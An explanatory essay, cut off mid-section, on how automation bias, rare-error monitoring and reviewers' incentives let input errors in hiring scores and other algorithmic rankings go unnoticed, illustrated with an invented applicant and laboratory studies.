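# Automation bias and undetected data errors in algorithmic scores and rankings

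## Scores, ranked lists and the ways their data go wrong

Employers, lenders, courts and public agencies use software to turn records about people into scores, each a single number computed from many facts about a person or case. Sorting the cases by score gives a ranked list. Staff usually read the list from the top down to a cut-off, the score or rank below which the organisation rejects cases or never opens them. Near the end of the process, a human reviewer sees the score and either makes the decision or approves it.

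Scores and rankings depend on the data behind them. When software misreads a document or attaches one person's record to somebody else, it usually still produces a score in the normal range. A reviewer may then show what psychologists call automation bias, which is following an automated output despite available information that contradicts it, such as the original document. Automation bias only partly explains why bad data survive review, because often nobody opens the document.

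Hiring is a good example of this, and such software is now common there. In December 2025 SHRM, a professional body for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals, of whom 39% had AI in their HR function and 27% had it in recruiting. In extra-large organisations, the HR figure was 60%. SHRM's article on the survey, *AI HR 2026 from hype to measured human centered impact*, lists screening and matching résumés among the most common recruiting uses. These figures only roughly indicate how common scoring is, because the 27% includes employers that use AI only to write job adverts and probably leaves out simple points tables, which few people would think of as AI.

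Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. The employers tended to use automated tools early, before any direct human contact, for tasks such as scoring and ranking candidates from their CVs. Because the employers volunteered, their answers show how firms use these tools but not how many firms do.

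### From a CV to a decision

Ana Ruiz, an invented applicant, applies to be a payroll manager. She worked for three years at a hospital and then for five at a bus company. Her CV lists dates in a narrow left-hand column and jobs in a wide right-hand one. The CV is the source record, the original document from which the software takes its inputs. An input error is a fact that is wrong, missing or attached to the wrong person in the data the scoring software receives.

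The first chance for an error comes before anybody looks at the CV. The ICO's *Key findings* describes how some application forms open with yes/no questions about legal requirements and essential qualifications, known in the trade as "kill questions". If Ruiz mistypes her answer about the right to work, the software filters her out without computing a score. The ICO says this outcome is not a "decision", since the software enforces a fixed rule and evaluates nothing about the applicant.

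If she answers correctly, a program called a parser extracts the text from her PDF and sorts it into fields such as employer, job title, start date and end date. Her two-column layout can cause errors at this step. About 20% of CVs have multi-column layouts that break the normal reading order, according to *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* by Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who built the extraction system that Alibaba uses in hiring. They compared several systems on 100 real CVs. Among the job and education entries that each system found, a widely used commercial parser got 7.9% of the dates wrong, while the language model Claude 4, working from the raw text, got 2.1% wrong.

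A CV with four past jobs has eight employment dates. If each date independently had a 2.1% chance of being wrong, about 16% of such CVs (1 − 0.979⁸) would contain at least one wrong date. At the commercial parser's error rate, the share would be 48%. Real errors probably cluster in badly laid-out CVs, which would make both shares lower, and newer language models may well do better.

Missed facts are harder to notice than wrong ones. *JobMatchAI* (2026) describes a job-matching tool whose developers tested its parser on 45 labelled CVs. Of the skills the parser extracted, 94% were correct, but it found only 12% of the skills in the CVs. Someone checking each extracted skill would have found few errors, even though most of the skills were missing. The developers identified these misses as the main limit on the quality of the matching that followed. Language models can also invent job titles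 or skills, as *Augmented Fine-Tuned LLMs for Enhanced Recruitment Automation* (2025) describes. Zhu and colleagues guard against this by discarding any job whose employer and title do not appear in the original text, but this check cannot recover a job that the parser missed.

Next the software attaches the extracted fields to a person. If the employer's database contains another Ana Ruiz, software that matches on names alone may merge their records. The software may also have extracted the name incorrectly. The *JobMatchAI* parser scored 0.64 for names, where 1 means it found every name and made no mistakes. Even a correct match can leave outdated data in the record if, for example, Ruiz applied to the same employer in 2019 as a payroll clerk with one year of experience and the software keeps the old entry.

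If a CV parser reads a two-column layout one column at a time, it can separate the dates from the jobs and leave the date fields empty. A carelessly written program that adds up years of experience then counts the empty fields as zero. Since zero is also a valid value, "unknown" and "none" look identical. Developers can avoid this by marking missing values, as in *JobHop v2* (2026), a dataset of career histories taken from CVs, where the language model's instructions are to write a dash wherever a value is missing. False zeros also occur outside hiring, for instance in the child welfare screening tool that De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

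Ranking and the cut-off let a gap in points determine whether anyone reads a CV, though they add no new facts. The ICO gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reading them all at five minutes each would take one recruiter 833 hours, or about 22 working weeks, so employers understandably want a cut-off.

### The same error in three kinds of tool

Suppose Ruiz is one of 200 applicants and the recruiter reads the top 20. The employer uses a points table, a fixed list of criteria with a number of points for each.

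| Criterion | Points available | With the correct input | With experience stored as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 5 a year, up to 8 years | 40 | 0 |
| Relevant degree | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Payroll certificate | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Skills from the advert | 3 each, up to 5 skills | 12 | 12 |
| Second language | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **100** | **87** | **47** |
| **Rank among 200** | | **6th** | **118th** |

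Ruiz would rank sixth if her data were correct, and the recruiter would almost certainly read her application carefully. The error puts her far below the cut-off, so the applicant who should have come 21st takes the last place in the top 20. The recruiter still sees 20 names with plausible scores.

A recruiter who scrolled down to Ruiz would see her name, a score of 47 and a rank of 118. The score would not look odd, because it is correct for a recent graduate who has the same degree, certificate and skills but has never held a job. If the screen also broke the score down by criterion, the recruiter would see no points for experience, which would suggest a weak applicant rather than a parsing error. Only her CV would show the error. Even if the parser had lost only the five years at the bus company, Ruiz would have 62 points and would still miss the top 20 if 20th place required 74.

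A statistical model replaces the fixed points with weights estimated from past cases. Suppose a logistic regression predicts the chance that an applicant would pass the interview. Each fact adds to or subtracts from the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. If each year of experience adds 0.25, recording eight years as zero lowers the log-odds by 2. Ruiz's log-odds would be 0.85 if her correct estimate were 70%. The error would lower them to −1.15, which is a 24% chance of passing. The recruiter sees "24%" on a list where many other applicants have similar estimates.

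A language model that reads the CV directly may not need an experience field. The employer's software sends it the text of the CV and the job description and requests a score out of 100. The model might well cope with Ruiz's two columns, since in the tests by Zhu and colleagues Claude 4 had the best overall result on dates without any repair of the layout. But it cannot recover a page that was lost in the upload. If that page contained her work history, the model would score her as if she had none, and would probably add a fluent paragraph about her lack of experience.

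### Input error, model error and group bias

In the worked example, the points table applied its rules correctly to a false fact. A model error, by contrast, is a bad score computed from correct inputs. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) compared CVs before and after small additions, and in one example almost all the language models tested ignored an added educational credential. The credential was in the text, so checking the records would not have helped. Ruiz's error was in the data, so a better model given the same zero would still score her wrongly.

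Group bias is a pattern in which members of one group fare worse than members of another for reasons unrelated to the job. A common measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Group bias can arise even when every record is accurate, and an error like the one that affected Ruiz can occur equally in all groups and leave the ratio unchanged. The two overlap if, for example, a parser makes more errors on the CV formats of one country.

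### Names for the reviewer's mistakes

Early research on automation bias focused on aviation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka divided the bias into two types of error: omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they act on a wrong output despite available contrary evidence. In one experiment, students flew a simulated aircraft with gauges they knew were always right and a computer aid they knew could be wrong. On average, they followed the aid in 3.92 of the six cases where it contradicted the other instruments.

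A recruiter who leaves Ruiz's CV unopened because nothing marked it as misread makes an omission error. A recruiter who has the CV open, showing eight years of work, but rejects her because of her score of 47 makes a commission error. Both terms apply only if the recruiter could have checked the CV. If the software hides every CV below the cut-off, the recruiter can't see the information that contradicts the score, and calling the outcome automation bias blames the recruiter for the software's design.

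Complacency, a term from the same research on operators of automated systems, means monitoring a system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias separately, but the review explained both by where people direct their attention. The two terms are still worth distinguishing because complacency concerns how much someone checks, while automation bias concerns what they end up doing.

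People can also give an algorithm too little weight, typically after seeing it err. This is called algorithm aversion, a term Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced in *Algorithm Aversion*. They found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and that people turned away from the algorithm even when they had seen it outperform the human.

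These seemingly contradictory findings come mostly from different sorts of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mainly used diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle establish the truth, while research on algorithm aversion has mainly used forecasts. A hiring score mixes the two. A recruiter can look up whether Ruiz has eight years of experience, but can only predict whether she would be a good payroll manager.

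### Disagreeing with a score and finding the wrong input

Suppose the recruiter knows the bus company, remembers that its payroll runs well, and invites Ruiz to an interview despite her score of 47. This is a corrective override, a decision that departs from a wrong score in the right direction, whether or not anyone found the cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw such overrides among child welfare hotline staff, who had information from the phone call as well as the score.

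Ruiz gets her interview, but the database still lists her with zero years of experience, and the parser still scrambles two-column CVs. If a fifth of the 200 applicants used such layouts, as many as 40 could have the same fault in their scores, and the recruiter does not know all of their employers. A recruiter might also notice an error that doesn't change the decision. If the parser had missed one of Ruiz's skills and lowered her score by three points, the recruiter could correctly leave the decision alone because 84 is still well above the cut-off.

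Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar distinction in their framework for human oversight. Real-time oversight means stopping or changing a single output. Systemic oversight means watching many cases and then repairing the system, and is often done by different people, such as developers. They describe error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it, which a recruiter can do without ever learning about the zero. The success of error detection depends partly on how detectable the errors are.

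Researchers who record only final decisions in an experiment or field study can count corrective overrides, but they cannot calculate the detection rate, which is the share of errors in the reviewed cases that the reviewer finds. To calculate it, they also need to record what the reviewer opened or ask what the reviewer thought was wrong.

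## Why a plausible score gives little reason to check the data

### Many sets of facts give the same score

Ruiz's score of 47 could belong to several quite different applicants. If the points table counts experience in whole years, seven combinations of facts add up to 47. One is the recent graduate mentioned earlier, and another is somebody with seven years of experience and four skills but no degree, certificate or second language. A recruiter can't work out the facts from the score, so 47 on its own doesn't show that one of Ruiz's facts is wrong.

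Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little a normal-looking score should reassure anyone. Suppose 2% of records contain an error and 90% of those still give a normal-looking score. Suppose also that correct records always give one. Then:

P(error | normal score) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.018 / 0.998 ≈ 1.8%

Of every 1,000 records, 20 contain an error, and 18 of those 20 have scores that look as normal as those of the 980 correct records. A normal score therefore lowers the chance of an error only from 2% to about 1.8%. Even that drop depends on correct records never having odd scores. If 10% of them did, the chance of an error given a normal score would still be 2%.

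An odd-looking score is much more informative. If 1% of correct records looked odd, about one in six odd-looking records would contain an error. But a recruiter who checked only those records would miss 18 of the 20 errors.

The 2% figure keeps the arithmetic simple, and real rates may be higher. If 16% of CVs have at least one wrong date, as estimated earlier, a normal score would lower the chance of an error to 14.6%. The 90% figure matters more, and it depends on the kind of error. Anyone would notice an applicant with 190 years of experience, but a false entry of zero could go unnoticed because many real applicants have no experience.

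A more detailed display could restore some of the lost information. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, notes that a missing degree or date is not evidence against the applicant, and suggests that software should ask for the missing item, such as proof of a certificate. Software can also show a confidence level. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which looks at AI tools in regulated firms, found that reviewers could not safely skip any of a tool's output when it gave no confidence signal. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share needing review fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. A confidence signal would help Ruiz only if the parser assigned low confidence to her missing dates. If it stored the zero with high confidence, the recruiter would skip her record.

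### What a check costs

Checking everything takes time, and most checks find nothing. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the record contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss that finding it avoids, and c is the cost of the check. Take p = 0.02, d = 0.6, L = £200 and c = £3. The expected gain is £2.40, so each check loses 60p on average and skipping it is rational. Once the recruiter has seen a normal-looking score, the expected gain falls a little further, to about £2.16.

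Small changes to these invented numbers would reverse the answer. The check would break even at an error rate of 2.5%. At the original 2%, a check that never missed an error would be worth £4. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), which models how readers treat AI-written papers, uses this simpler case of a check that never misses an error. In its model, verifying is at least as good as trusting when the chance of an error times the damage is at least the cost of verifying. A screen that showed the parser's dates next to the original CV might both raise d and lower c.

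The inequality also treats each record separately, which undervalues finding the cause of an error. If Ruiz's zero led somebody to the fault in the parser, the employer could correct other two-column CVs too. If ten more applicants each stood to lose £200, L would be £2,200 and the expected gain would be £26.40.

How long to check is a separate choice. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and missing it means losing ten hours. Checking then saves time overall only if more than 0.85% of the AI's drafts contain an error. If 2% do, the model's optimal check lasts about 4.3 minutes and has a 58% chance of finding an error if there is one.

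In this model, a more accurate tool may not lead to fewer errors in the finished work. As long as the tool's error rate is above the threshold, a well-informed reviewer responds to a better tool by checking for less time, and 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. The reviewer also has to know the true error rate, because someone who believed that a 2% rate was ten times lower wouldn't check at all. To be 95% confident that the rate was below the threshold, a reviewer would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

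Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) propose that people similarly weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. On their account, explanations of AI outputs have often failed to reduce overreliance because they did not make checking easier.

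### When the applicant bears the loss

Most of the £200 loss falls on Ruiz, who misses a chance at a job. The employer loses less, since the applicant who takes her place in the top 20 may be nearly as good. The recruiter would have to spend time on the check and may never hear about the error.

Suppose the recruiter would bear only £5 of the loss, perhaps through an awkward complaint. The recruiter's expected gain from checking is then 0.02 × 0.6 × £5, or 6p, against a cost of £3. Even if every record contained an error, the recruiter would only break even. At an error rate of 5%, the check is worth £6 to everyone together, twice what it costs, but only 15p to the recruiter, who still has no reason to do it.

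Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a general version of this problem in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result, while the institution has its own gains and losses. Some workers check less than would be best for the institution, even though they have no behavioural bias and know exactly how accurate the AI is. Very small differences in how well workers can check may also lead them to behave very differently. The model doesn't include anyone in the applicant's position, so it probably understates the problem in hiring.

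An employer could pay recruiters a bonus for every file that ends up correct. However, 98% of records are correct anyway, so nearly all of the money would be for files that needed no correction. The bonus would have to be £250 a file to make a £3 check worthwhile (3 / (0.02 × 0.6)), or £2,500 if a better parser cut the error rate to 0.2%.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove more generally that when pay is linear in accuracy and workers are risk-neutral, the expected payment needed to keep them checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Under any scheme that bases pay only on accuracy, the payment must grow without limit as errors become rarer. Their result builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. One implication is that a firm might rationally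 prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps the people checking it engaged.

The proof assumes that the employer can't see how much effort workers make. Hiring software can log whether a recruiter opened a CV, but not whether the recruiter compared it with the extracted data. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than on how often the AI fails.

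### Errors below the cut-off stay out of sight

A recruiter could not learn the true error rate from the top 20. If ten vacancies like the one Ruiz applied for drew 2,000 applicants in all, the recruiter would open 200 applications, the top 20 for each vacancy. At a 2% error rate, 40 applicants would have wrong data. If each error erased all of the person's experience, and errors were equally common among strong and weak applicants, about four of the 40 would belong in a top 20, and the errors would push all four out of it.

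The recruiter now opens the 200 files, checks each one perfectly and finds no errors. If those files were a random sample, this result would justify 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1.5%, but the true rate is 2%.

Recruiters are more likely to notice errors that raise a score. If the software gives an applicant someone else's work history, that applicant may climb into the top 20, where the recruiter can open the CV and see the mistake. With enough errors of this kind, mistakes would be more common in the opened CVs than in the rest, and the recruiter would underestimate the tool's accuracy. For CV parsers, however, missed facts are probably the bigger problem. The *JobMatchAI* parser missed far more skills than it invented, and on a points table a missed skill can only lower the score. If that small test is typical, recruiters who judge these tools by the CVs they open will usually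 overestimate the tools' accuracy.

Nobody interviews Ruiz, so an interview can't correct the impression. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, meaning that outcomes exist only for cases that an earlier decision selected. It affected *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), which used past applications to compare ways of screening CVs. Its data included demographics for every applicant, but hiring and offer outcomes only for those the firm had interviewed.

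A similar problem in medicine is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Doctors are less likely to confirm a negative test result with a definitive test, which may be expensive or invasive, as *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) examined an algorithm that flags patients from their health records. When reviewers checked every flagged patient but only some of the others, they could correctly measure the share of flagged patients who had the condition. Other measures of accuracy were substantially biased unless the calculation accounted for the uneven checking.

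Similarly, opening the top 20 can show how many of them belong there, but not how many of the other 180 do. Somebody has to open a sample from below the cut-off to find that out.

Long experience may not help either. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a decision maker who supervises a machine and learns whether it was right only after acting, as when a doctor orders a biopsy. Under some conditions, the supervisor never determines whether the machine is better than they are, and sometimes wrongly concludes that it is.

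### Attention and practice

Much of what recruiters check depends on habit, not on a calculation of expected gains for each CV. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes how a habit of not checking reinforces itself. A reliable system, a heavy workload and a person's attitude to technology all make them less likely to check the underlying data, or to take it in when they look. The system is usually right, so usually nothing bad happens, and this strengthens the habit. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove it.

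A hidden cut-off would strengthen this loop. A pilot who misses an instrument failure may well find out soon afterwards, but a recruiter who never opens Ruiz's CV sees no sign of a problem, whether the score is right or wrong.

Calling this complacency requires some idea of how much checking is right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation and applied it to data from earlier experiments. People with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

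In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made a different argument, that automation erodes the skills people need to step in. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated the routine work and left operators to watch for faults and take over. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and operators who no longer run the plant lose the practice it requires. Their knowledge also fades, because it develops through use and feedback. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

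Watching for rare faults is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A box that recruiters tick to confirm they have reviewed an application could fail in the same way.

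In hiring, a recruiter who is out of practice could still compare a date on a CV with a date in a database, because that takes little skill. Suspecting an error is harder. A recruiter who has read hundreds of payroll CVs might wonder why someone with a payroll certificate and no work history was applying to be a manager, while one who has only ever worked from ranked lists might not.

Bainbridge's advice on design applies more directly. Automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late, so "automatic systems should fail obviously". A parser that turns missing dates into zero years hides its failure. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That warning conflicts with Yin and colleagues' proposal to plant errors, although lost trust may do less harm in hiring,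 where a recruiter who doubts a score can open the CV. Laboratory experiments on rare errors give some evidence on whether people find more errors when errors are common.

Much of Bainbridge's evidence is now old. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument with case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

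### When it makes sense to rely on the score

Skipping a check is reasonable when the effort outweighs the likely benefit, as long as the recruiter's estimate of the error rate is roughly right. Once the CV is open, comparing eight years of work with a zero takes only a few seconds, so even a small chance of an error justifies it. A recruiter who still rejects Ruiz, perhaps because seeing 47 first affected how they read the CV, shows automation bias in the full sense. A recruiter who skips checks because 200 clean files suggested that the parser never fails has reasoned well from misleading evidence, and telling them to be more careful won't give them better evidence.

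These differences matter for rules that rely on a human reviewer. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect. Green argues that such policies also create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for an algorithm's faults onto front-line staff.

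There is nonetheless a strong case for leaving scores alone. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants. People may also be too confident in their own judgment to use good advice. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) reports three experiments in which participants used five cues to judge whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could look at the answers of an equation that was right 77% of the time, but seldom did. They performed worse than the equation and were highly overconfident.

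Reviewers can also damage good data. Suppose a recruiter checks 1,000 records, fixes 12 of the 20 errors and wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct records. That introduces about ten new errors, so £3,000 of checking leaves only about two more records correct. Spending the money on a better parser would probably do more good.

This is a persuasive case against routinely checking every file, but the evidence that an equation combines facts better than a person does applies only when the facts are correct.

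## Laboratory experiments in which reviewers could check the data

Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments in which people work with a computer aid that is sometimes wrong, while other information available to them shows the right answer. The experimenters know every right answer, so they can count how many of the aid's errors each person misses, which an employer can seldom do.

### The flight simulator experiment

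*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) set the pattern for this research. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid. This appears to be the simulator experiment mentioned earlier, and Skitka's report to NASA gives more detail. The students used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight flights, 100 events required them to press a particular button. The aid announced these events and named the button, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Students could check the aid just by glancing at another part of the screen.

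Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an article in the trade magazine Aviation Today, presented the results as a warning about modern cockpits.

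The aid still helped overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with it averaged 83.0 correct responses and those without it 71.9. On the 12 events where it failed, the averages were 5.6 and 11.8. If the differences per event stayed the same at other error rates, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed more than about 20% of the time. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found the same pattern in a simulated air traffic control task, where people with an aid did better than those without one when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong.

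The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

The experiment could not show whether students failed to look at the gauges or looked and then preferred the aid. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined an airliner whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They chose which engine to shut down 18 times, each time with different figures for how reliable the two sources were. On average they favoured neither source, and they usually went with the more reliable one. In a scenario about a car, 69 other students also favoured neither source on average. Skitka took this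 as evidence that people follow wrong aids because they don't check other sources. But the scenarios stated both readings, so students could not overlook either one.

### Opening the data and still missing the error

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded which system data participants opened. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify which of nine it was and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an aid that proposed a diagnosis, and a fourth group worked without one. Students had to click to see tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, which then stayed visible for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four readings were enough to confirm or refute the diagnosis. The students had passed a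 test on the system, and the experimenters had explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the nineteenth incorrectly. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one identified the fault correctly. The students were still checking the readings. On the earlier faults they had opened an average of 93.5% of those they needed, and 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it.

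Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, while the others spent about as long as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the student had checked and what the readings had been. Eleven students had followed the aid:

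- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was in fact much lower.
- One remembered all the contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway, without giving a clear reason.

Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four had similar gaps in recall. The students answered the questions after making their decision, so some may have noticed a low reading and then misremembered it to fit that decision. The timing in the first experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Professional pilots make similar mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that when pilots of aircraft with computerised displays described how they had reached a decision, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had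 not been there.

This matters for any rule that tells reviewers to check the source. Suppose an employer requires recruiters to open the CV before rejecting anyone, and the software logs each opening. A recruiter who has just seen Ruiz's score of 47 and her lack of points for experience could open her CV, glance at the dates, and believe that it showed no relevant work, while the log recorded full compliance. In the first capsule experiment, a rule about opening the data could have helped only the seven students who had skipped something. Even if all seven had then rejected the wrong diagnosis, 11 of the 42 students (26%) would still have followed it. A better rule might require the recruiter to enter the years of experience shown on the CV, so that software could compare the answer with the stored value.

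It is hard to say how often people look at the data without noticing that it contradicts the aid. Across both experiments, only 16 people opened all the data and still followed the aid, and at least one of them had noticed the contradiction. Manzey and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with a similar task, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not checked properly, and a rule requiring them to open the data might well have prevented their errors.

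### When errors are rare

Reviewers could be worse at spotting errors when errors are rare, even in the records they do open, because people who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. The best-known evidence comes from visual search, such as a security officer checking X-rays of luggage. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one in a hundred did.

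A recruiter who reads a CV for anything that seems wrong is in a similar position, because they can't tell when the search is complete. A recruiter who compares the dates on a CV with the dates in a database knows which items to compare and when the comparison is finished, so the rarity of errors probably matters less. But Wolfe's volunteers had to look at every picture, whereas a recruiter who rarely finds an error can stop opening CVs altogether and miss even the errors they would have found by looking.

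A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people make significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that is constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) similarly links over-reliance to the long period of good performance that often comes before an aid's first failure.

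The second capsule experiment tested part of this explanation. Manzey and colleagues varied how many correct diagnoses came before the final wrong one, and whether the students had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session. The table shows how many followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | Aid had never failed | Aid had failed once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
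| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| **Total** | **9 of 44** | **2 of 44** |

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors. Nearly all of the large apparent benefit of seeing one failure came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the difference was only three students against two, which is too small to support much of a conclusion either way. In the long sessions, students who had seen a failure still checked more, opening 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others.

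These results are relevant to whether planted errors would keep people checking or, as Bainbridge warned, make operators lose trust in the system. The early failure sharply reduced trust. Trust ratings then rose slowly but stayed below the other group's until that group also saw a failure. So Bainbridge was right about trust, although in this case the loss of trust went along with more careful checking. One laboratory session can't show whether recruiters would stay careful for months after finding a single planted error.

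### Fewer errors that are harder to catch

Making a tool more accurate can also change which errors remain. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) studied this with four commercial face recognition algorithms in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its settings*. These algorithms compute a similarity score for two photographs and declare a match if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the algorithm takes two different people for the same person.

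The researchers collected false matches from four algorithms at three levels of strictness and showed them to 801 volunteers with no special training. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of photographs, nine of different people and three of the same person, with no time limit. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches as the same person at the loosest level and 21% at the strictest. They recognised only 67% of the genuine matches. The four algorithms had similar accuracy, but at the strictest level the volunteers caught significantly more of the false matches from two of them than from the other two.

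The stricter setting is still much safer overall, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of its false matches. In a million comparisons between different people, the loosest setting would produce about 1,000 false matches and the strictest about 10. If reviewers accepted 8.5% of the first group and 21% of the second, about 85 false matches would get through at the loosest setting and two at the strictest. The true acceptance rates may be lower for photographs of this quality, because Edakoth and colleagues deliberately picked the most similar pairs at each level.

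The volunteers never saw the algorithm's decision, so automation bias cannot explain the result. The errors were harder to see, but they weren't rare, since three quarters of the pairs showed different people. In an office, a reviewer might see the algorithm's decision and face errors that are both rare and hard to see.

CV parsers could well develop in the same way. A crude parser might read 2015 as 2105, which anyone would notice. A better one might make far fewer mistakes, but most of them would be harder to notice, such as attaching the right dates to the wrong job.

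### Experiments with AI suggestions

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports the experiment most similar to the work of checking extracted data. In it, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures against ten tables from company reports, which always contained the correct numbers. Each figure came with a sentence attributing it to an AI, but the experimenters had prepared the figures by hand and planted four types of error that language models often make when they extract such data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the study.

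Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong accepted more of the wrong figures than those who only had to mark it. This fits the argument about the effort that checking takes. A recruiter who must retype a work history to report one wrong date has a reason to let the date stand. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who viewed it favourably.

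Experts also defer to wrong suggestions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Participants did this alone first and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Participants could zoom in on the tissue and see which cells the AI had detected.

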